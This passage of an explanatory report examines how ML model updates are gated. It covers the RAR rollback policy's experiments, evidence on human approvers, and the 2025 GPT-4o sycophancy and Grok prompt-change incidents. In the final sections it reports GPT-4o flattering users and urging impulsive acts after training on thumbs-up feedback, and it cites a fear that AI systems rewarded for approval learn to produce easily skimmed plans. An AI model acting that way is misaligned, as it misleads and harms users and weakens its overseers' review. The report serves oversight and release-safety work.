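RAR checks inputs and counts waiting times as cases arrive, but its accuracy checks lag by the label delay. In the main experiment the delay is 800 cases, so when case 10,000 arrives, the latest accuracy figure covers cases only up to 9,200. Of the three causes of rollback, only corrupted inputs can trigger a stop without waiting.

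RAR has one other fast check, for a candidate that gives the same answer to every case while the incumbent's answers still vary. It also requires the two models to disagree often, but RAR does not act on disagreement alone, because a good candidate should disagree with the outdated incumbent nearly all the time after a new law reverses the right answers.

The slow clock determines how long a full response takes. RAR waits for answers three times, once before retraining and once in each canary stage. If the detector is quick, the whole cycle takes about

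(800 + 0.7 × 2,700) + (800 + 300 / 0.2) + (800 + 600) = 6,390 cases.

At 2,000 applications a day, that is just over three days. But the benefits office waits six weeks for its audits, so the three waits alone would take 18 weeks. The candidate would sort about 100,000 applications, most of them in the second stage, before RAR could decide whether to keep it. RAR rolls back a candidate if the answers have not arrived by the time limit for each stage, so with a short limit this office would never promote a candidate.

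Many organisations wait even longer for correct answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at days to weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. One way to shorten the wait is to pay people to label cases. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), a fuller account of the interviews with engineers described earlier, mentions a company whose freelancers label "20 or so" cases a day by hand. At 20 a day, the 900 answers that RAR's canary needs would take 45 days. Caseworkers who re-sorted 100 applications a day could supply them in nine days.

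Fast checks that need no correct answers cannot replace slower checks that wait for them. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into about 590,000 card transactions and ran checks of the fast kind. The checks detected drift in every monitoring period when the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. Fraudsters who keep their purchases looking ordinary cause the second kind of drift. RAR's input checks had a similar gap. They caught 99.9% of the cases that the researchers corrupted crudely, but only 0.5% of those corrupted to evade the checks.

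### What each response costs

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its *net utility*, the number of right answers minus the cost of its actions:

U = right answers − (C_r × retrainings) − (C_a × alerts) − (C_b × rollbacks)

The unit of cost is one wrong answer. The ratio ρ is the cost of a retraining in that unit, so at ρ = 100 a retraining costs as much as 100 wrong answers. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining, to account for the time someone spends reading it, and a rollback costs 20% as much.

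Suppose three policies each handle 100,000 applications, with these invented results:

| Policy | Right answers | Actions | U at ρ = 1 | U at ρ = 100 | U at ρ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86,000 | None | 86,000 | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Retrain at every signal | 90,000 | 20 retrainings | 89,980 | 88,000 | 80,000 |
| RAR | 89,000 | 6 retrainings, 20 alerts, 2 rollbacks | 88,993 | 88,260 | 85,300 |

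RAR's actions cost as much as 6 + 1 + 0.4 = 7.4 retrainings. RAR gives 1,000 fewer right answers than the policy that retrains at every signal but saves 12.6 retrainings, so it is the better of the two when ρ is above 79. When ρ is above 405, RAR's actions cost more than the 3,000 errors they prevent, and the office should leave the model alone. RAR is the best of the three policies when ρ is between 79 and 405.

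The relative costs are guesses, though other researchers have made similar ones. In Drift2Act, Lamaakal and colleagues set the cost of a retraining at 12 units, a rollback at 1.5 and handing cases to a person at 0.3, so a rollback costs 12.5% as much as a retraining. The cost of a retraining is harder to settle. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include collecting and cleaning data, the experts' time and the risk of deploying something new, as well as computing. Sadeghian and colleagues originally planned to compare policies at values of ρ from 0.1 to 5. At ρ = 1 an alert costs a twentieth as much as one wrong answer, which is far too little if an engineer has to get up at night to deal with it. They acknowledge that their range was too low and also report results at much higher costs.

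### Streams, rivals and predictions

A *stream* here is a long series of past cases in time order. The eight real streams include electricity prices, weather, flight delays and insect sensor readings, and each contain between about 18,000 and 1 million cases. One of them, made of poker hands, has hardly any drift and serves as a control. The researchers made the other five from real streams by adding abrupt, gradual or recurring drift, by corrupting inputs, or by corrupting inputs and then adding drift.

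RAR's six rivals were:

- doing nothing;
- retraining on a schedule, every 2,700 cases;
- retraining at every detector signal and releasing the new model at once;
- sending alerts only;
- retraining at every signal, with RAR's canary added;
- retraining at a signal only if the expected saving covers the cost.

The researchers made six predictions before the main runs. They did not register the predictions externally or keep the plan under version control, so outsiders cannot verify that the predictions came first. This matters less than usual because most of the predictions failed.

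| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| RAR has the highest net utility on most streams and at most prices | It did not. Frequent retraining led at low prices, and no policy led everywhere at high ones. |
| Rollback limits the damage from corrupted inputs | Quality rollbacks followed the corruption in 22 of 30 runs, but RAR still scored about 25,800 below retraining at every signal. |
| Alerts reduce needless retraining at no loss of net utility | RAR retrained less before the added drift or corruption on all five streams, but had lower net utility on four. |
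| Abrupt drift brings more retraining, gradual drift more rollbacks, recurring drift more alerts | Only the last held, by a small margin. |
| The canary makes bad releases less costly | The researchers stopped the planned test because some releases came too near the end of a stream to measure. Two related comparisons went against the canary. |
| Separate holds for corruption and poor quality speed up recovery | They made no clear difference to accuracy on the planned stream. On a stream built afterwards to show the effect, accuracy was 67.0%, against 62.5% with one fixed hold. |

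The last result shows that separate holds can help, but not how often they do. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that both versions would still have been on hold if the drift had come 200 cases earlier.

### When retraining is cheap, the canary costs more than it saves

At ρ = 1, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every signal had the highest average net utility on every stream. On a stream of forest-cover records, retraining at every signal scored about 401,000, RAR 372,000 and doing nothing 237,000. RAR did much better than doing nothing, but its caution meant about 29,000 fewer right answers than retraining at every signal. The poker-hand stream was the only one where restraint lost practically nothing. RAR never retrained there, while the schedule produced 379 useless retrainings.

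The researchers then switched off RAR's canary, which also disabled rollback because a rollback can start only from a canary. They changed nothing else. Net utility rose on 11 of the 13 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on the poker hands. The gains ranged from 167 to 18,621, or roughly 1% to 10% of the cases in a stream.

Part of the loss arises because an outdated incumbent keeps making mistakes while the candidate is on trial. The canary also rejected many candidates that would have been improvements. On the forest-cover stream, adding the canary to the policy that retrains at every signal led to 57 rollbacks per run. A trial of 600 cases can reliably detect a difference of about 2 to 3 points, but detecting a 1-point difference takes between 1,700 and 6,800 cases, depending on how often the models disagree. A gate that keeps the incumbent whenever the evidence is unclear will therefore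 reject many small improvements.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) independently reached a similar result in 3,933 runs, though the correct answers arrived immediately and there was no canary. For models that stay fixed between retrainings, accuracy after an abrupt change averaged 70.3% with scheduled retraining and about 61% with either of two policies that waited for a sign of trouble. One of these policies retrained whenever recent errors passed a threshold, and it often used up its limited number of retrainings on random noise before the real change came. It did much better when deployment was slow, because the delays stopped it from retraining so often.

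Dasari also found that the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model learned a little from every new case. This would not suit the benefits office, because the model would change 2,000 times a day and the head of claims would have no fixed version to approve.

### When retraining is expensive

RAR did better at high prices. On four streams there was a range of ρ in which it beat doing nothing, scheduled retraining and retraining at every signal, all at once:

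| Stream | Range of ρ |
|---|---|
| Corruption, then abrupt drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest-cover records, unmodified | 146 to 1,706 |
| Added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Such prices are plausible. If correcting a wrongly sorted application costs the office €20, and a retraining with its tests and approval costs €4,000, ρ is 200, which falls within three of the four ranges.

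The result on these four streams rests on only two datasets, because the first and last streams come from the same electricity data and the middle two from the same forest data. On the first stream, RAR beat the policy of retraining at every signal when all policies used a decision tree, but did worse when the researchers replaced the tree with a different kind of model. The 30 runs of each policy differ only in which cases the candidate received during its canary, so agreement among them does not show that the result would hold on other data.

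RAR did less well against the policy that retrains only when the expected saving in errors is at least ρ. For example, if accuracy has fallen 5 points and the next signal is likely to come after 4,000 cases, retraining is expected to save 200 errors, so the policy retrains only if ρ is 200 or less. This policy beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams at ρ = 1 and at ρ = 10. At ρ = 1,000, RAR was ahead on five streams and behind on seven. Its two largest wins there came on the forest data, where the other policy almost stopped retraining and its accuracy collapsed. An office that mainly wants to avoid wasted retraining could start with this calculation before it builds a canary.

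RAR's performance also depends on how often the data change. On one insect stream, changes came at least 25,497 cases apart, about four times RAR's full cycle, and RAR beat the policy of retraining at every signal, even at ρ = 1. On another stream, old patterns returned every 2,253 cases, so RAR could not finish one response before the next change. Its estimate of the incumbent's earlier accuracy was also off by 31 points, because the comparison period mixed different patterns. Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted this weakness. An office can check for it in advance by comparing the length of a full cycle with the usual time between changes.

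### Harms that net utility does not count

Every wrong answer counts the same in these experiments. In the benefits office, an error that delayed a payment by a day would count as much as one that left a family without rent money. If a typical error cost €2,000 instead of €20, ρ would fall from 200 to 2, where RAR does worse than frequent retraining. The formula therefore makes a gate look less useful as errors become more serious. That is reasonable if a bad release only adds ordinary errors, since faster updates prevent more of those, but wrong if the gate exists to stop a rare release that does something much worse.

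The results give a rough estimate of how much worse than an ordinary mistake a failure must be for the canary to be worthwhile. On the stream with added abrupt drift, the canary led to 1,376 fewer right answers, so it would have been worthwhile if it had prevented one failure as harmful as 1,376 ordinary mistakes. On the unmodified forest-cover stream, the failure would have to be as harmful as 14,242 ordinary mistakes. A hospital might accept either loss of accuracy, but a shop that recommends films would probably accept neither. The experiment cannot show how often a canary would catch such a failure, because none of the streams contains one.

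Sadeghian and colleagues measured bad spells by recording the largest fall in accuracy over any 500 cases. Adding the canary to the policy that retrains at every signal reduced that fall on only 6 of the 13 streams, so the canary did not reliably protect against long runs of ordinary mistakes either. This weakens the case for it even among people who care mostly about the worst outcomes.

Lamaakal and colleagues report safety and cost separately, and the systems rank differently on each. In their hospital-image test, the alarm-only system exceeded the risk limit most often but cost only 3.2 units to run, far less than their own controller, which never exceeded it. Scheduled retraining cost 41.5 units and still spent 9 steps above the limit. Combining safety and cost into a single score would require choosing how much weight to give each unsafe step, and the ranking of the three systems would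 depend on that weight.

The experiment involves no people, so nobody reads the alerts. Each alert is logged and incurs a small penalty, so the alerts-only policy gives the same answers as doing nothing but always scores slightly lower. In the benefits office, an engineer who got an alert in September could have found and corrected the fault in the form. The experiment leaves out such repairs, which are the main reason to send alerts.

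The experiment also leaves out the human approver. Shankar and Garcia interviewed engineers who reviewed the results themselves and supervised each model's move from one stage to the next. Sadeghian and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the escalation path in fields such as credit and healthcare, because an automatic rollback can quietly restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. An approver who took two days would lengthen a cycle of 6,390 applications by 4,000. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often the approver catches a bad candidate that passed the automatic tests.

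## The people who approve: what experiments show

Waiting two days for the head of claims is worthwhile if she notices faults that the automatic tests missed. Most of the evidence on whether people notice a machine's errors comes from experiments in which somebody judges a single case, such as a defendant or a medical scan, with a program's answer on the screen.

### When the machine is wrong

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it. The researchers attributed an error to automation bias when a clinician gave the AI's wrong answer on a scan they read correctly without it.

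The AI still helped overall, raising the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It corrected them on 833 of the 8,000 readings and misled them on 132. Those 132 readings matter most for an approver, whose job is to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the clinician was right without its help, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. This happened even though the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them.

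Other experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows how strongly bad advice can sway people, but not how often it does so at work, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

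Approving a release is most like checking a finished document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. The physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements.

### Judging how good the adviser is

An approver might do better by learning when to trust the tests. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this kind of judgement on 554 online workers. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a statistical tool's prediction, and everyone earned more for accurate estimates.

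People without the tool wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% of the defendants who committed none. The rate was 14.8% for people who saw the tool's predictions and 10.1% for the tool alone. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw its predictions did better than the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relation to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. The more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

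They also added a bias of their own, raising the tool's risk estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

Green and Chen ran a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, that added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the advice. Almost all of the presentations made people more accurate, but none led people to rely on the tool more when it was more reliable. The participants in both experiments were not judges or loan officers, who may behave differently.

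Telling approvers to be more suspicious may not help. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, point to the danger of relying on a tool too little, and in the first experiment on defendants, the few people who always followed the tool did best.

The benefits office can limit the damage by letting the head of claims refuse a candidate that passed the tests, but not approve one that failed. She can still block good candidates, though. Suppose 100 candidates pass the tests and 5 of them are bad. If she refuses 30% of the bad ones, roughly what the physicians managed, and 10% of the good ones, she stops 1.5 bad releases and 9.5 good ones. Her review is then worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about six times as much harm as the loss of a good one.

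### From a scan to a release

None of these experiments tested people approving a release, and the differences could make an approver more or less likely to miss a problem than the participants were. The clinicians spent about 9 seconds on each scan when they had AI help, while the head of claims can spend days on a candidate and ask for more tests. She also doesn't have to review 200 candidates. These two differences alone make it wrong to use the miss rates above as estimates of hers.

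But she gets much less practice. If the office reviews four candidates a year and one in twenty is bad, she sees a bad one every five years on average. The online workers could not judge a tool from 25 cases, and she would need more than six years to see 25 candidates.

A release approver's evidence is also harder to check than a radiologist's. A radiologist has the scan on the screen and can ignore the AI's suggestion, but an approver usually sees a summary of tests that other people chose and ran. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for test reports, extra time will help an approver only if she uses it to examine the tests themselves.

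Code review is closer to release approval, although a code reviewer reads the product itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who supervised AI coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. An approver who signs off on a release because it passed every test makes the same assumption.

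Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising a machine also erodes the skills needed to supervise it. The better a system works, the less practice its supervisors get, so they are least prepared for the rare case when they have to step in. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence is people's own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act.

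Loss of skill could affect the head of claims, even though she won't tire from hundreds of permission requests. After five years of automatic sorting, few people in her office may still be able to recognise a complex application. The caseworkers who re-sort 100 applications a day for the monitoring score would keep that skill, which is another reason to have people rather than a judge model do some of the checking.

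Recent work on assurance treats the reviewer's performance as an open question. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, requires direct evaluation of human review, including when it happens and how it can fail. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that even competent reviewers can judge only the outputs that reach them. Its own experiment did not test reviewers. Neither paper gives a miss rate for release approval, so an office that wants one has to measure its own.

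### How approval becomes a formality

If the head of claims must approve every change to a prompt, input definition or threshold, her four approvals a year could become 400, or nearly two every working day. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving changes but stop paying close attention to them. Sending her only the consequential changes, as Alenezi proposes, would protect her time, but someone would have to decide which changes are consequential.

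A good record, like a heavy workload, can lead reviewers to check less. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When the researcher told them the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review. In all 16 cases where an error got through, the reviewer had never looked at a line that exposed it. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the numbers don't transfer to people. Still, an approver who has signed twenty good releases in a row has a similar reason to stop opening the files behind the summary.

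Deadlines also push the office toward approval. If it refuses a candidate, the team immediately misses its deadline and knows who caused the delay. If it approves a bad candidate, the first audit results come six weeks later, and by then the blame may be spread over everyone who worked on the release.

The team that wants the release usually also prepares the evidence, and it can mislead the approver without hiding anything. If nobody thought of testing self-employed applicants separately, the summary has no separate result for them, and the physicians' record with omissions suggests the approver may not notice. Over time, the team also learns which summaries are approved quickly. Mitchell and colleagues fear a similar loop in AI training, where a system rewarded for approval learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. A vague worry also tends to carry less weight than a table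 of passed tests, as testers' doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025.

Some approvers can ask questions but can't refuse. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person can override the system. Similarly, an internal auditor who finds a signature on every release can't tell whether the signer was able to refuse. A more useful record would show what happened the last time somebody refused, and whether a manager overruled them.

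The default also matters. If the software releases a candidate unless somebody objects within 48 hours, an approver's absence on holiday has the same effect as approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, this changes the approver from a gate, without whom nothing happens, into a switch.

A high approval rate is poor evidence that reviewers are approving models without checking them, because most models submitted for approval should be good. If one in 50 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who signs everything approves 100%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, or whether review times fail to rise for more complex work. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve the measure rather than the review. For example, an approver could leave a file open without reading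 it.

### What a second signature adds

If two reviewers each miss 55% of bad candidates, and their misses are independent, requiring approval from both would reduce the share missed to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). This calculation doesn't hold if one reviewer's misses are related to the other's.

Suppose that 40% of bad candidates have a fault that the team's summary does not show, such as the untested group of self-employed applicants. The other 60% have a fault that is visible in the summary, and each reviewer overlooks a visible fault 25% of the time. One reviewer alone misses

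0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

and two reviewers who read the same summary both miss

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 44%.

Ten reviewers would still miss 40%, because none of them can see the hidden faults. In general, if m is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault, two equally skilled reviewers who work separately both miss

(average of m)² + variance of m.

Squaring the miss rate is correct only when every fault is equally hard to spot. Here the variance adds 13.5 points to the 30%.

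Requiring two signatures can also make each reviewer less careful. If each relies on the other and so overlooks half of the visible faults instead of a quarter, the pair misses 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 55% of all faults, the same share as one careful reviewer working alone.

Now suppose the second reviewer has caseworkers test the candidate on a fresh sample, and this exposes half of the hidden faults. The pair then misses about 24% of all faults (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.25).

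| Who reviews the candidate | Bad candidates that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 55% |
| Two, if their misses were unrelated | 30% |
| Two who read the same summary | 44% |
| Two who read the same summary and rely on each other | 55% |
| Two, one of whom runs separate tests | 24% |

The percentages are invented, but the order of the first three rows does not depend on them, as long as some faults are harder to see than others. The same problem arises with judge models that make the same mistakes.

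The distinction also matters when an organisation asks for an independent reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees a system should not benefit from its approval, though they present no experiment on whether this catches more errors. *Beyond accuracy* notes that a single public body may both justify an assessment and scrutinise it. Moving the reviewer to another department removes a reason to approve the system but gives her no new information. She also needs access to the data, and enough staff to run a test the team did not choose.

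Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, according to the Spanish AI agency's guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The rule doesn't cover model releases, but it would be worth requiring the same separate verification for them, so that a countersignature on a colleague's decision would not be enough.

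### Criteria and written reasons

Unlike the other remedies, criteria fixed beforehand can work without anyone's attention. Software can reject a candidate that falls below a minimum, so the approver can look for faults that the criteria don't cover because nobody anticipated them. A junior approver under pressure can also point to a fixed rule instead of defending her own judgement to a manager.

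Giving approvers more explanation does not reliably stop them from accepting bad advice. In an experiment described in *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, physicians received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. With one kind, their accuracy was 93% when the advice was right and 24% when it was wrong. With the other, it was 85% and 26%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise. A longer summary from the release team could likewise make a bad candidate model more convincing.

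None of these experiments separately tests reasons that the approver writes herself. A reason such as "All tests passed" adds nothing to the test report. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption an approval depends on. The head of claims, for example, might write that she assumes the 500 test applications include enough self-employed people. An auditor can check that assumption, and writing it down may prompt her to check it first.

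They also propose that people record their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, so that it does not anchor them. The approver could read the results for each group and write down her decision before opening the team's recommendation. This takes little effort, but they note early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Another approach is to withhold advice where it is most likely to mislead. In the knee-scan study, AI help made clinicians less accurate over part of the range in which the AI was unsure. The researchers estimated that hiding the diagnoses most likely to mislead would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They assumed that clinicians would fall back on their unaided answers, and did not test the change on new readings. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores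 the same remedy for predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients. A promotion gate could likewise withhold the "pass" label when a score is so close to the threshold that chance could explain the difference, so that the approver would have to look at the numbers.

### Planted errors

Planting faults is the most direct way to test whether an approver notices them. AESIA's non-binding guide recommends a "forced error" mode that tests staff with deliberate mistakes before a system's release and again in training. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range. The guide restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could turn into a real one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change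 of task or retraining.

Both proposals are about people who check a stream of outputs, but a release approver sees too few candidates for an occasional fake to reveal much. The office would need a separate exercise, which could give her 20 old release files, ten of them altered. One might be missing the results for an age group, and another might have test applications that also appear in the training data. The ten unaltered files matter as much as the altered ones, because without them a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

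If a reviewer catches eight of the ten faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches none, it is probably below about 31%. The exercise can therefore identify someone who approves everything, but it can't distinguish a good reviewer from an excellent one.

A test with planted errors will probably make a reviewer look better than she is. People pay more attention when they know they are taking a test, and *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can overstate how many real ones a reviewer would find. Planted errors can also cover only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. A better test would use models that were approved for release and later failed in service, with a reviewer who does not know how they turned out.

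## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: one release that passed review and changes that avoided it

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, would suit a test of this kind. Some of the company's testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI released it because of good results, then withdrew it within a week because it flattered people. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began posting about South African politics in May 2025 and praising Hitler in July, both times after a change to the instructions given to the model. A promotion gate that examined only new model versions would have missed both changes.

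### Why the update flattered people

After a model's basic training, OpenAI gives it prompts, rates its answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusts it towards the answers that rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to try to please the user. As well as complimenting people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

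OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into an update. In April, each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, so the tests of the combined model were the last chance to see their combined effect before release.

### What each check measured

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
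| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in long, informal use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Trial on a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.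 An organisation can find gaps like this by listing every rule in its behaviour policy alongside the test that covers it.

A sycophancy test might still not have stopped the update unless OpenAI had also set a threshold for blocking release. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch.

The user trial was also less independent than it looked, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind OpenAI had just used to train the model. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys praise at first may come to distrust it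 after many answers.

### When testers and numbers disagree

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users, and that staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The people who approved the release may then have known that some testers were uneasy without knowing that colleagues had specifically complained about sycophancy.

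The order of events may also have mattered. According to the newspaper, the testers objected to HH after it had already won the user trial. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI released HH because of the trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The good test results should not have settled the matter, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of candidates have a fault that the tests cannot detect, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, testers would feel uneasy about 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so a candidate that worries them has a 24% chance of being faulty. Good test results don't change this figure, because the tests cannot detect the fault.

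If users like the fault, a good trial result is evidence of a fault. If 80% of faulty candidates win their user trial, compared with 40% of sound ones, then 24 faulty candidates and 38 sound ones worry the testers but win the trial. The chance that such a candidate is faulty rises to 39%.

Even at 39%, most such candidates are sound, so delaying them makes more sense than rejecting them all. OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, so a week spent finding out what bothered the testers would have been a short delay. The testers could have saved examples, and other staff could have counted instances of unearned praise in a few hundred answers from the candidate and the incumbent, giving the approver a measure of the quality in dispute.

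### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paid subscribers were still waiting for it, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some of them had the faulty model for about five days.

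OpenAI was watching usage and user feedback that weekend but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in service for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, but they do show that flattery from a chatbot can be harmful.

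OpenAI rolled back to the late-March version, called GG, and described its answers as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. When an incident exposes a missing test, an organisation should also run the new test on its standby versions, because a rollback may otherwise restore a milder form of the same fault.

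### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise about tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its GPT-5 replacement, where lower is better. In early trials on real users, the replacement gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paid users. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader produced both scores, the test would be no more independent than April's thumbs-up trial.

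The new tests still had gaps. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the default model since August scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and its October replacement scored 0.976, where 1 would mean that every answer was acceptable. OpenAI makes these test conversations difficult on purpose, so the scores do not show how often either model failed in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had released the August model after the April reforms with a weakness that its standard release tests did not yet cover.

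Behaviour tests can now stop a model earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment test, roughly a check of whether the model acts as its developers intend, that it had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI introduced this step as part of tighter security for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about flattery.

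OpenAI has a mixed record of explaining model updates to users. Its April 2025 release note, which BGR quotes, mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded. The 28 May 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes* gives more detail about an update to a model's style, explaining that answers will be easier to read and less often overlong. It also warns users that they will lose one feature, but it lists no known limitations of the model's behaviour.

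The promise to let testers' judgement block a launch is the hardest to check. Outsiders can read a published score, but they would learn of a blocked launch only if OpenAI announced it. Commercial pressure on such decisions remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year, a measure similar to one on which HH had done well.

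### Grok in May: someone went around the review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. The new text instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that Grok then answered questions about unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence.

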